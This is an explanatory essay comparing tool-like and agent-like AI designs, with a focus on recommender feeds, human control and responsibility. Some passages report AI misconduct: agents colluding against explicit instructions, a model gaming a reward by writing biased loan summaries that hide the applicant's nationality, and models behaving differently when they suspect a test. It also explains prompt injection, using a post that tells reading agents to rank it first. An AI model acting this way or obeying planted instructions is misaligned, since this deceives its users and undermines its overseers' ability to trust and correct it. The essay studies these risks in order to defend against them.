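Gwern has two main objections to relying on tools, and the better known is economic. Suppose a program works on a job for nine hours and a person then spends one hour checking the result. If the program becomes nine times faster, the job takes two hours, and checking takes half of that time. Even if the program were instantaneous, the job would still take an hour. In general, if a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the original time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the program improves.

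People can also start to make a system's results worse. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that the programs suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now mainly prepare openings.

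Chess has a fixed goal, so a person who can't improve a program's moves has little left to contribute. Someone planning a holiday also decides what would make it a good one, and a program that plans faster doesn't take over that decision. Waiting for a person to check a program's output matters much less in some jobs than in others. A stock trader may lose money in a fraction of a second, but a patient with a slow disease loses nothing if a doctor spends ten minutes checking a program's diagnosis.

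Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the economic pressure to remain. His economic objection is a prediction about what people will buy, and it leaves open whether a tool could do the same work more slowly.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's other objection is that tools will be less intelligent, because a system learns more when it can choose what to do next. A medical trial that researchers may stop early can often settle a question with far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Neural networks do better when they can choose which parts of their input to focus on. He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to answering questions.

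The proof assumes, as he says, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also leaves open whether the best tool would be just as good, or good enough. And many of his examples are choices within a calculation. A translation program that concentrates on certain words hasn't acted on the world, and Karnofsky's step 1 allows such choices.

Chai and Railton make a stronger case by treating every action as an experiment that can correct the agent's picture of the world. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input.

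People can learn from AlphaZero's moves without letting it make any decisions for them, and it learned in a simulated game, where its mistakes harmed no one. A system can therefore learn by acting in training and then serve as a tool. This is harder for a feed algorithm because nobody has an accurate simulation of its users, so its experiments would affect real people before it was ready to advise anyone.

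Recent progress somewhat supports the idea that learning by trial and error matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Software can easily check answers in these fields, which suits reinforcement learning, though companies had also made a particular effort to improve their models there. But a model that learned to prove theorems this way can still print its proof for a mathematician to read.

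Some jobs require a system to act before anyone could approve its decision. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi may have to do this to avoid an accident. Karnofsky's tool can't do this job, however intelligent it is, because it only displays results for a person to act on. An engineer could still restrict the taxi to driving, which is a much smaller departure from that design than building a general agent.

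### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, wants to build highly intelligent AI that doesn't pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI. They argue that people could dangerously lose control of an AI system only if it combined three elements, so removing any one would prevent most such dangers. Their design removes the pursuit of goals and restricts one of the other two elements.

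| Element | Meaning | In Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances | The range of things a system can do | Restricted to giving probabilities in answer to questions |
| Goal-directedness | Preferring one outcome to another | Removed |
| Intelligence | Knowledge and the ability to reason with it | Kept |

A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves in order to win, but a program that estimates how likely a photograph is to show a cat is not goal-directed if its training rewards only accuracy. Scientist AI would similarly estimate how likely an answer is to be true, by producing theories that explain its data and then combining them.

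*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system. Software would first label most of the training text as things people had said. Given "someone wrote that the bridge is safe", the predictor would have to work out whether the bridge was safe and why the person wrote that. This should let it learn about human goals without imitating them.

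Training would also never reward a predictor for what happened after people used its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, and also some ordinary business practices. For example, a company could not try two versions on the public and keep the one with better effects. The company with two rankers did this and ended up with the one that moved users to H.

The paper's main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

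chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training data about equally well. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor could cause the harms they have in mind only through many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards such errors for their effects. Both expectations rest on arguments rather than measurements, and the limit is reassuring only if R and C are small enough. The paper specifies what the labelling software must achieve but does not provide a finished method.

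### How agency could return

A predictor could become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asked it what an agent would do next to reach a goal, and another program carried out each answer and reported back the result. The 2025 paper acknowledges this danger and proposes a guardrail, a second copy of the predictor that estimates the risk that an answer would cause harm and blocks the answer if that risk is too high. The paper adds that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international agreements.

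Turning a predictive model into a system that acts can take very little extra software. The neural network behind X's feed only makes predictions, but a ranking formula uses them to choose which posts to show.

Bengio and colleagues want to use a similar division deliberately. If a system has to act, they would put its goals and decisions into separate code that people can inspect, and have the predictor check its actions for harm. Their proof doesn't cover the safety of agents built this way. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes such agents as a current research direction. The plan therefore keeps the predictor a tool and makes the rest of the system closer to List's comprehensible agent.

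Predictions can also influence events without any extra software. Suppose a trusted system predicts that a bank will probably fail. Depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the system had predicted that the bank would survive, depositors would have kept their money in it, and it would have survived. Either prediction would have been correct, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should make.

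The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if its answer had no influence. The system then no longer chooses between possible answers, but its prediction may be wrong because people do hear it in the real world. The 2026 paper instead has the predictor work out the effects of each possible announcement, and separate code chooses between them by stated criteria. Someone then has to decide whether those criteria should favour keeping banks open, which is a goal, but at least one that people can read.

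### Forbidding a combination

Bengio's design is a choice for engineers, whereas Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to limit what anyone may build. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at levels that match or exceed the most capable people.

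Aguirre would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties. A driverless taxi could act alone because it only drives, and a general research assistant could be highly intelligent if people closely supervised it. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", so his tools include some machines that Karnofsky would call agents.

Aguirre proposes enforcing the limit through hard caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. He thinks governments could enforce these caps because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Developers who combined all three properties in one system would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability, and safety requirements would be stricter for riskier systems.

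This answers part of Gwern's economic objection, because a company that saves on wages by removing people might lose more in court. But computing power doesn't measure autonomy or generality. Someone can make an existing language model more autonomous by adding software for memory, planning and action, as the researchers who built Smallville did. Caps on the computing power used to run the model would limit how much such a system could do, but wouldn't stop anyone from building it. Aguirre wrote in his March 2025 proposal that autonomy lagged behind AI's other abilities, but it has grown quickly since then.

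### Tools in development, agents in use

By late 2026, Scientist AI was still in development. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' models. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) put LawZero's staff at about 40 in July 2026. A LawZero vice-president told Patriquin that it might build an entirely new model "maybe at the end".

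LawZero has published theory and some experiments on existing models. In one experiment, described on its research page, researchers disturbed open language models' internal activity at one sentence, and the models could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. This result may help people understand language models, but it doesn't test whether a predictor without goals can be both capable and safe. Larger tests may follow, because LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) reported in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million.

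Companies have been building agents. Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI, in which 99% said they were exploring or developing agents. AI systems already drive vehicles, make financial trades and help run industrial processes.

The research organisation METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then tests AI agents on them. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

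This growth has surprised even people who follow it closely. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

The 27 hours are how long the work would take a person, not how long it takes the model, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. The figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in people's times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

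### What the spread of agents shows

Gwern was right that people would build and use agents despite the risks. METR's time horizons show that agents can do a great deal of work that skilled people would otherwise do. But they don't show that tools couldn't have done the same work, because METR compares an agent's success with the time a person needs.

A fairer test of tools would give skilled people the same model and let it suggest and explain each step, but not carry any out. Suppose a person who takes 27 hours alone could finish in ten with this help and nearly always succeed. A company might still prefer an agent that succeeded half the time, because it could run the agent several times for less than ten hours' wages. We could conclude from this choice that the agent was cheaper, but not that the tool was unable to do the work.

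Such a test might give different results for different kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, a person who decides what is worth doing adds a lot to such work, and Karnofsky's division between calculating and choosing reduces performance less there than in chess. This could change quickly as models improve.

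The spread of agents makes the tool approach more urgent for its supporters. In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio complained that companies had released agents that colluded with one another against explicit instructions. He wrote that projects like LawZero lacked time and people.

### Advice that people always follow

A map program gives advice that drivers are free to ignore. Gwern argues that when drivers stop ignoring it, they become "appendages" of the program, and its advice can make traffic worse. Braess's paradox is a standard example of how this can happen.

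Suppose 4,000 people drive to work by two routes. Each route has a motorway that always takes 45 minutes and a bridge that takes one minute for every 100 cars. One route crosses its bridge first and the other crosses its bridge last. If half the drivers take each route, every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The map program then finds a back road that connects the two bridges and takes almost no time. The first driver to use it crosses both bridges in 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so the program recommends it to everyone. Once all 4,000 drivers follow the advice, each bridge takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80, which is 15 minutes longer than before. The advice is still correct for each driver, because anyone who went back to a motorway would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

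A program that recommends the fastest route in the current traffic, without adapting to its own influence on drivers, is not an agent under the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues. It has large effects because drivers follow its recommendations, but it doesn't have the goal of causing those effects.

Suppose engineers retrain the program on records of past journeys and reward it for shortening the average journey. It might learn to stop mentioning the back road, which would bring everyone's journey back to 65 minutes. The retrained program would adapt to its influence on drivers, as the two-state planner adapts to its influence on viewers. It would be more useful to drivers as a group, even though it withheld a faster route from each of them.

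Both programs display a route and leave the driving to people, so Karnofsky's distinction between displaying and acting doesn't separate them. They differ in what training rewarded, which is the distinction Bengio and colleagues use. Restricting affordances doesn't help much here either, because a system that can only give advice can, in effect, do whatever the people who follow its advice can do.

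A person can always follow advice and still be in control. An experienced driver might have accepted every route a navigation program has suggested so far because each was good, and still refuse one that led into a flooded street. A driver who has forgotten the local roads might accept that route too. The two drivers' records would look identical until the program made a serious mistake, so counting how often people accept advice can't show whether they are still making the decision.

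Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this by treating the release of an answer as an action, which their guardrail can block if it predicts too much harm. The guardrail might block a prediction that would start a bank run, but it probably wouldn't block the advice about the back road, which delays each driver by only 15 minutes, unless someone had thought to count a slower journey for everyone as a harm.

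## Which designs leave people in control

A driver who has forgotten the local roads can't judge a navigation program's advice, even though she still steers the car. Control therefore depends on whether people can see what a system is choosing, predict what it will choose next, change its choices and stop it, as well as on who carries out the last step. Designers who want AI to be a tool usually try to give people these abilities through visible settings. Those who want comprehensible agents would let people hand over a job to a system whose goals they understand.

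### Sliders or a delegate

Computer scientists were arguing about these two approaches in the 1990s. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts from debates at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, see the result at once and can easily undo it. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory defended software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act for the user, who can meanwhile do something else.

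Shneiderman demonstrated FilmFinder, which showed about 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. A user could drag a slider to remove long films or press a button to keep only dramas, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. Titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. A user who had removed too many films could drag the slider back.

The agents from Maes's laboratory took over more of the work. Kasbah bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and hold out until near the end of two months before lowering the price. The student knew Kasbah's goal and limits because he had set them. Letizia tracked which web pages a person read, inferred her interests and looked ahead for other pages she might like. She could only guess what it had inferred about her, and users of most recommender systems are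 in the same position.

Maes thought the web was already too large and disorderly for sliders. She also thought people often don't want to do a job themselves. She would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface. Delegating means giving up control over the details, but she insisted that users must understand what an agent does and be able to take control back.

Shneiderman welcomed these requirements, though he thought most work on agents ignored them. He also conceded that software could adapt out of sight if the part people used stayed predictable, just as a car engine constantly adjusts its fuel mixture while the pedal always does the same thing. Maes replied that agents need good direct-manipulation interfaces too, and suggested a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user would probably like. By the end, they agreed on much of the design.

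The comparison with an engine is less reassuring for a feed. An engine adapts to deliver the speed the driver asks for, whereas a feed may adapt to increase watch time, which its user never asked for. Maes also had in mind tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. But the effects of many small suggestions can add up, as they did when X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed.

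### Automation and control together

Engineers have long used a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level, a person makes every decision, and at the highest, the computer makes them all and ignores the person. The scale implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this and treats automation and human control as separate dimensions.

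| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Much human control** | Playing the piano | A surgical robot that helps a surgeon cut more precisely |
| **Little human control** | A mousetrap | An airbag |

An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, so it is reasonable that it gives people little control. Most feeds also combine much automation with little control, but they don't need to act that fast, since nobody is harmed if a page of videos waits for an instruction. People may still prefer not to give one. As Maes said in 1997, users sometimes want to be couch potatoes.

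Shneiderman gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation. Its designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to override it. The pilots could not see the system or predict what it would do.

Even a harmless machine can be hard to control for someone who doesn't know how it works. During one of the 1997 debates, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman knew how the focus worked and the colleague didn't, so the same design gave Shneiderman much more control.

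Many people now instruct software by typing into an empty text box. Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, objects that the box gives no hint of what the software can do. ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, for example, but he says most users are unaware of them. He would keep the box and add a panel of options for the goal, style, tone and format of an answer, because people find it easier to recognise an option than to remember it. He also thinks a panel would remove the suggestion that a humanlike agent is answering.

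Shneiderman wrote to Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, that any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed that computers are tools but thought the phrase understated the stakes. He thinks AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know and reduce their motivation to learn, because companies deploy these systems as if they had agency. A panel that sets the tone of an answer won't help users notice that the answer is wrong.

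Ryen White, another search researcher, told Shneiderman that questions of control especially interested him now that AI can take on long, complex tasks. A panel works best when a person can say at the start what she wants. If an agent then works for several hours, she also needs to see what it is doing and be able to interrupt it. Shneiderman reports no test of his panel. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that was useful and measurably better for learning than an empty box.

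### Explanations and settings for feeds

Researchers have tested more detailed controls for feeds, though mostly in small studies. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, built a mock-up that looked like TikTok and had four features for managing personal data:

- sliders for how much each of five kinds of data counts, such as search history or friends' activity
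- a coloured icon on each video that shows which kind of data mattered most in selecting it
- a setting for whether recent behaviour counts more than older behaviour
- a diary that shows how the user's past actions changed the feed

If a user moves a slider to give her clicks and likes more weight, she should see more green icons, so she can check that the slider worked. In interviews, 19 participants explained how such features helped them understand the recommendations and how their own actions affected what was recommended.

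The mock-up had no working recommender, so the study could not show whether a real feed would follow the slider settings. The sliders also control only which data a system uses. A feed limited to search history could still use it to maximise watch time.

Understanding a feed doesn't necessarily make people feel in control of it. An experiment with 161 people varied how much an interface explained and how much it let people change. Explanation alone did not give people a sense of agency, and it may even have left them feeling less powerful than recommendations with no explanation would have. Explanation combined with controls significantly increased their sense of agency, especially when the controls directly affected the results. One possible reason is that an explanation draws attention to decisions that people can't change. If so, List's proposal to make systems explainable would give users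 little control unless they could also act on the explanations.

These studies mostly measured how people felt. People can feel in control of a slider that does nothing, or fail to notice that a setting has improved their feed. To measure control itself, researchers would have to compare what a feed showed after a user changed a setting with what it would have shown otherwise.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, note that typically only a small minority of people use the settings they already have. People may ignore these controls because they often don't work, as Mozilla found in research cited by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) in *CTRL-Rec*, rather than because they don't want control. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that users overwhelmingly want more say and try to get it through what they click on.

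One person's effort can also serve many others. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* reports that Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Someone who would never adjust a slider may still pick a feed that a stranger has adjusted well. She then depends on the stranger's judgment, but switching feeds is easier than leaving the platform.

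### Requests in plain words

Settings can only offer choices that a designer thought of. Carroll and colleagues therefore let people type requests such as "funny and witty but not mean", and built these into an ordinary recommender. They had a language model judge how well many films matched many invented requests, then trained a smaller system to imitate those judgments. The final score is roughly:

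score = engagement score + *w* × match with the request

The weight *w* determines how much the request counts relative to predicted engagement. The match can also affect retrieval, the first stage of a recommender. If retrieval leaves out everything a user asked for, reordering the results later cannot bring it back.

The researchers tested the system with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd. Each spent eight minutes with ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus typed requests. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

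| Measure | Filters only | Filters and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| How controllable the system was | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| How easily they could express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with the recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Recommended films they had already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% (not a significant difference) |

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of film enthusiasts. They don't show what would happen on a social network, where posts are newer and more varied and the company loses money if people leave sooner. The researchers also chose *w* themselves. On a real platform the company would normally choose it, although Carroll and colleagues note that the company could easily let users choose.

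Some platforms have begun to offer such controls. On 10 December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for its video feed. AFP's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reports that it shows users the interests Instagram has inferred for them and lets them ask for more or less of a subject. Threads, another Meta app, added a similar feature in February 2026, described in Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of. The request changes her feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds.

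A request that lasts three days is long enough for a basketball final, but someone who wants to see less outrage would have to keep repeating it. Because the request is public, she may also hesitate to ask for fewer posts about drinking or an illness. Meta's *User Control* describes other options, including some for managing time on its platforms. These can help people stop scrolling, but until they reach a time limit, the feed keeps maximising the same thing.

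There is little public evidence about how well these features work. Meta's announcement of Dear Algo gives no measurements. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who tried Instagram's version found that the feed seemed to adjust surprisingly quickly, but the feature labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding and offered no way to ask for fewer ads. This was one person's informal trial. A proper test would give the feature to randomly chosen users and check several weeks later whether they were seeing more of what they had asked for than users who had made similar requests but hadn't received the feature.

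Two other designs would make requests easier to correct. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a permanent log of a user's instructions, each with "up" and "down" buttons in case the feed does too little or too much. *PILOT* (2025) describes an interface in which a language model turns a request into rules that take effect only after the user accepts them. This is close to the combination Shneiderman and Maes arrived at, since the software interprets what the user wants but the user can see and undo the result.

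### Agents that select what people see

Lazar and colleagues want to go further and replace the recommender with an agent built on a language model. The agent would need four parts:

1. a description of the user's preferences and relevant social values, which people can read and correct
2. a record of what it has already shown her
3. a way to find new items, on one platform or across the web
4. a language model that uses all this to decide what to show

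A user who keeps reading angry arguments but wishes she didn't could tell the agent so. The agent could also combine her friends' posts from several social networks into one feed, so she wouldn't need to open each app.

Lazar and colleagues want to protect what they call "attentional agency", the ability to direct one's attention deliberately and for reasons. They don't think people should do all the selecting themselves. A feed that shows every post from followed accounts in chronological order is easy to understand, but it leaves users with too much to sort through as the number of accounts grows.

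They identify four unsolved problems, though none looks prohibitive to them. The agent has to find good candidates without a platform's data, run cheaply enough, represent people's preferences reliably, and resist prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content, for example by writing in a post that any agent reading it should rank that post first. Prompt injection matters a great deal for control because an agent that follows plain-language instructions may follow the wrong person's.

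Even an agent that works well may serve someone other than its user. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish platform agents, which act for the company that controls them, from agent advocates, which act only for their users, as a lawyer acts only for a client. Today's platforms stand between users and sellers and take something from both. An agent that had read a user's messages and knew her habits could influence her much more precisely than a feed that relies on statistics about millions of people.

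Making an agent easier to understand doesn't solve this problem. If a platform disclosed that its agent favors posts from paying advertisers, users could predict the agent's choices but still couldn't change them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the norm unless people intervene, because the platforms already have the users and the data, and they have billions in investment to recover. Switching agents would also become harder over time, since a new agent would lack years of knowledge about its user. Kapoor and colleagues propose that advocates run on people's own devices or in an encrypted private cloud. This would require wide access to computing power and to models that platforms don't own, standards that let different agents work together, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

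### Finding out what an agent is trying to do

A list of preferences that anyone can read is a good start, but a language model still has to interpret it, and its user might want to know whether the model is really trying to follow it. This is hard to check because testing any method of detecting deception requires clear examples of AI systems trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a result. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) looked for such examples and concluded, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that researchers don't yet have the ones they need.

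Part of the difficulty is telling a plan from a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues describe a similar case in a language model. The model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which approved or rejected them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities but penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have worked out how to hide its reason, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries of those applicants.

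Role-play causes trouble here, as it does for lie detectors, because a model that lies in character may only be following instructions. And if a model contradicts itself between conversations, each statement may match what it treated as true at the time. Smith and colleagues therefore think that it is difficult to say what a current model believes or wants, and that in some cases there may be no definite answer.

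The same ambiguity could arise in a feed. Suppose an agent has instructions to avoid outrage but shows its user a furious post about immigration and calls it "an important local debate". The agent may have misjudged the post, it may have picked up a habit from training that rewarded engagement, or it may be trying to keep the user reading. Each possibility needs a different remedy, and asking the agent which is right may not help.

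Test results can also be misleading. While working on a task, some models produce statements that it may be a test. If a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what it will do for ordinary users.

Users can still check an agent by changing its stated goals, as an engineer could with the two-state planner. If someone replaces "local news" with "sport" in her list of preferences and her feed doesn't fill with sport, the list isn't controlling the agent. Smith and colleagues recommend that researchers use a more careful version of this method, making small changes to a model's situation and observing how its behaviour changes. But this method can't show how the agent will treat a case nobody has tried.

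### One request in both designs

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control even if no machine gains it. They need four things:

- They can set goals and revise them.
- They have a working loop of finding out what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it.
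- They have enough options to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system they rely on have goals that fit with theirs.

Suppose a user wants "less outrage, more local news". If nobody reports on her town, the goal is unattainable and no design can help. Otherwise, a tool-like feed might give her one slider for outrage and another for local news. The company's software labels each post and calculates how well it matches her settings, then adds this to predicted engagement as in the formula above. Two posts might score as follows:

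| Post | Engagement score | Match with her settings |
|---|---|---|
| An angry post about national politics | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A report on changes to local buses | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The angry post scores higher when *w* is 0.5 (0.85 to 0.75), and the bus report scores higher when *w* is 1 (1.2 to 0.9). The order changes when *w* passes 0.625. If the sliders' highest setting corresponds to a weight of 0.6, the angry post stays first even when she turns them all the way up. The feed then fails to track her reasons, because the company has decided that they can never outweigh this much engagement.

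Her own clicks can also undo the request. Suppose *w* is 1, but she keeps clicking on angry posts until their engagement score rises to 1.2. The angry post then ranks higher, by 1.3 to 1.2, although she hasn't touched the sliders. A company could prevent this by making her settings a strict limit on the number of angry posts.

She also has too few options. A calm report about a furious council meeting may count as outrage, so turning down the outrage slider also removes some of the council news she wanted. She can see that her feed contains less of it, but probably not why. A third slider would help only if the designers had anticipated her problem.

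An agent could handle this case better. She could tell it that she doesn't mind reading about angry people as long as the report itself is fair. A good agent would write this down, also apply it to school boards and planning disputes, and ask her about doubtful cases. But the agent would largely decide what counts as fair. She might not notice if it gradually removed all criticism of the council, because she would learn about local politics mainly from the posts it chose to show her.

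| What she can do | Feed with sliders | Agent with written preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **See** | Her settings, and perhaps each post's labels | Her preferences and the agent's stated reasons, which may not be the real ones |
| **Predict** | What moving a slider will do, if the labels are accurate | Roughly what the agent will choose, but less reliably in unusual cases |
| **Change** | Only what the designers made adjustable | Anything she can put into words, if the agent follows it |
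| **Stop** | She can reset the sliders or choose a feed in order of time, if the company offers one | She can switch the agent off, but may lose what it has learned about her |

An interface like the one in *PILOT* could combine the two. The agent would turn her sentence into rules such as "hide posts that insult people" and "show reports from within 20 miles", and she would approve them. The rules would make the feed easier to predict, but they would be cruder than the agent's own judgment. The report on the council meeting would be a problem again if it quoted someone there insulting the mayor. She would still need the company to give the rules enough weight.

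With either design, the user can't easily see what she is missing. The feed could show her a random sample of the posts it left out. If she would have wanted 2% of them, a sample of 20 has about a 33% chance of including at least one of those, and a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance. Few people will read a hundred rejected posts to check on their feed, so someone else would probably have to do it.

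## Who answers for what an algorithmic system does

A user who can't check what her feed leaves out depends on other people to answer for it. Answering for something can mean accepting blame or only paying for the damage. A restaurant may have to compensate a customer for food poisoning even if no reasonable precaution would have prevented it and nobody blames the cook.

People who regard algorithmic systems as tools hold the makers and operators responsible, as they would for any product. Some who regard them as agents think a system could one day be responsible itself, as a company can be. Some who reject the choice between tool and agent think users and feeds shape each other's behaviour in ways the law overlooks.

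### Harm that nobody could foresee

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adapts a definition of a "responsibility gap" from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap occurs when three things are true:

1. Something that can act, but that nobody treats as responsible, does harm.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for the harm.
3. If an ordinary person had done the same thing, that person would have been responsible.

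Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create responsibility gaps because their makers and operators cannot predict what the machines will do. List thinks such gaps are possible, but that unpredictability alone is no excuse. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but is still responsible if it bites someone.

Suppose the two-state planner moves a user into H, and she stays up watching angry videos and loses her job as a result. If the engineers could have found this effect by testing the planner on a few hundred people, they were careless, and there is no gap in responsibility. But if they tested it thoroughly and the harm occurs only in people unlike anyone in the tests, nobody was careless, even though we would blame a person who had deliberately changed her in the same way.

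Defenders of the tool view can reply that this also happens with ordinary products, such as a drug with a rare side effect. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which Aguirre proposes for the most powerful autonomous systems, the company would have to compensate the user even if it had been careful, and nobody would need to decide whether the planner had a goal. People already accept compensation without blame when a kettle has a defect that no inspection could have found.

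### Companies as agents

List thinks more than compensation may be missing. He compares AI systems to companies, which can pursue goals that differ from those of the people in them.

For example, suppose three directors will release a new feed only if it is both safe for teenagers and legal. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Should the company release it? |
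|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions pass, so the company releases the feed, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The directors still bear some responsibility, but List argues that their combined responsibility may be less than we would expect one person to bear for the same decision. He cites a ferry company that a commentator described as sloppy "from top to bottom". Legal efforts focused on individuals, but nobody was found responsible enough. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap.

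Wanting to close a responsibility gap doesn't make something responsible. If a hurricane destroys a town, we can't solve the problem by blaming the hurricane. List therefore sets three conditions for holding something responsible. It must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, have the information it needs to make them, and have control over its choices. Companies can meet these conditions through procedures such as ethics committees, and List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet them too.

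List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems meet these conditions or someone has taken full responsibility for them. Insurance or other assets would have to be available to pay for harm. Where a system can't be a moral agent, strict liability for its owners or operators could serve as a backup. He also supports a proposal to give such systems something like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct their decisions.

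It is unclear whether a feed would need a licence under this proposal, because society would decide which settings are high-stakes. A feed that shows millions of teenagers a hundred videos a day might be high-stakes, even though showing someone one video rarely matters much.

### Agents, moral agents and moral status

List's proposal depends on distinguishing agency, moral agency and moral status. An agent pursues goals. A moral agent can also judge its choices by moral standards and respond to those judgments. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that people can wrong it.

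| | Agent | Moral agent | Moral status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | Yes | No | Yes, on most views |
| Well-organised company | Yes, according to List | Yes, according to List | No, apart from its members' |
| Two-state planner | In the textbook sense | No | No |

Language-model agents are harder to classify, because their statements about right and wrong are only weak evidence of what guides them. List thinks consciousness could give an AI system a stronger claim to moral status, but in 2021 he considered this possibility very hypothetical.

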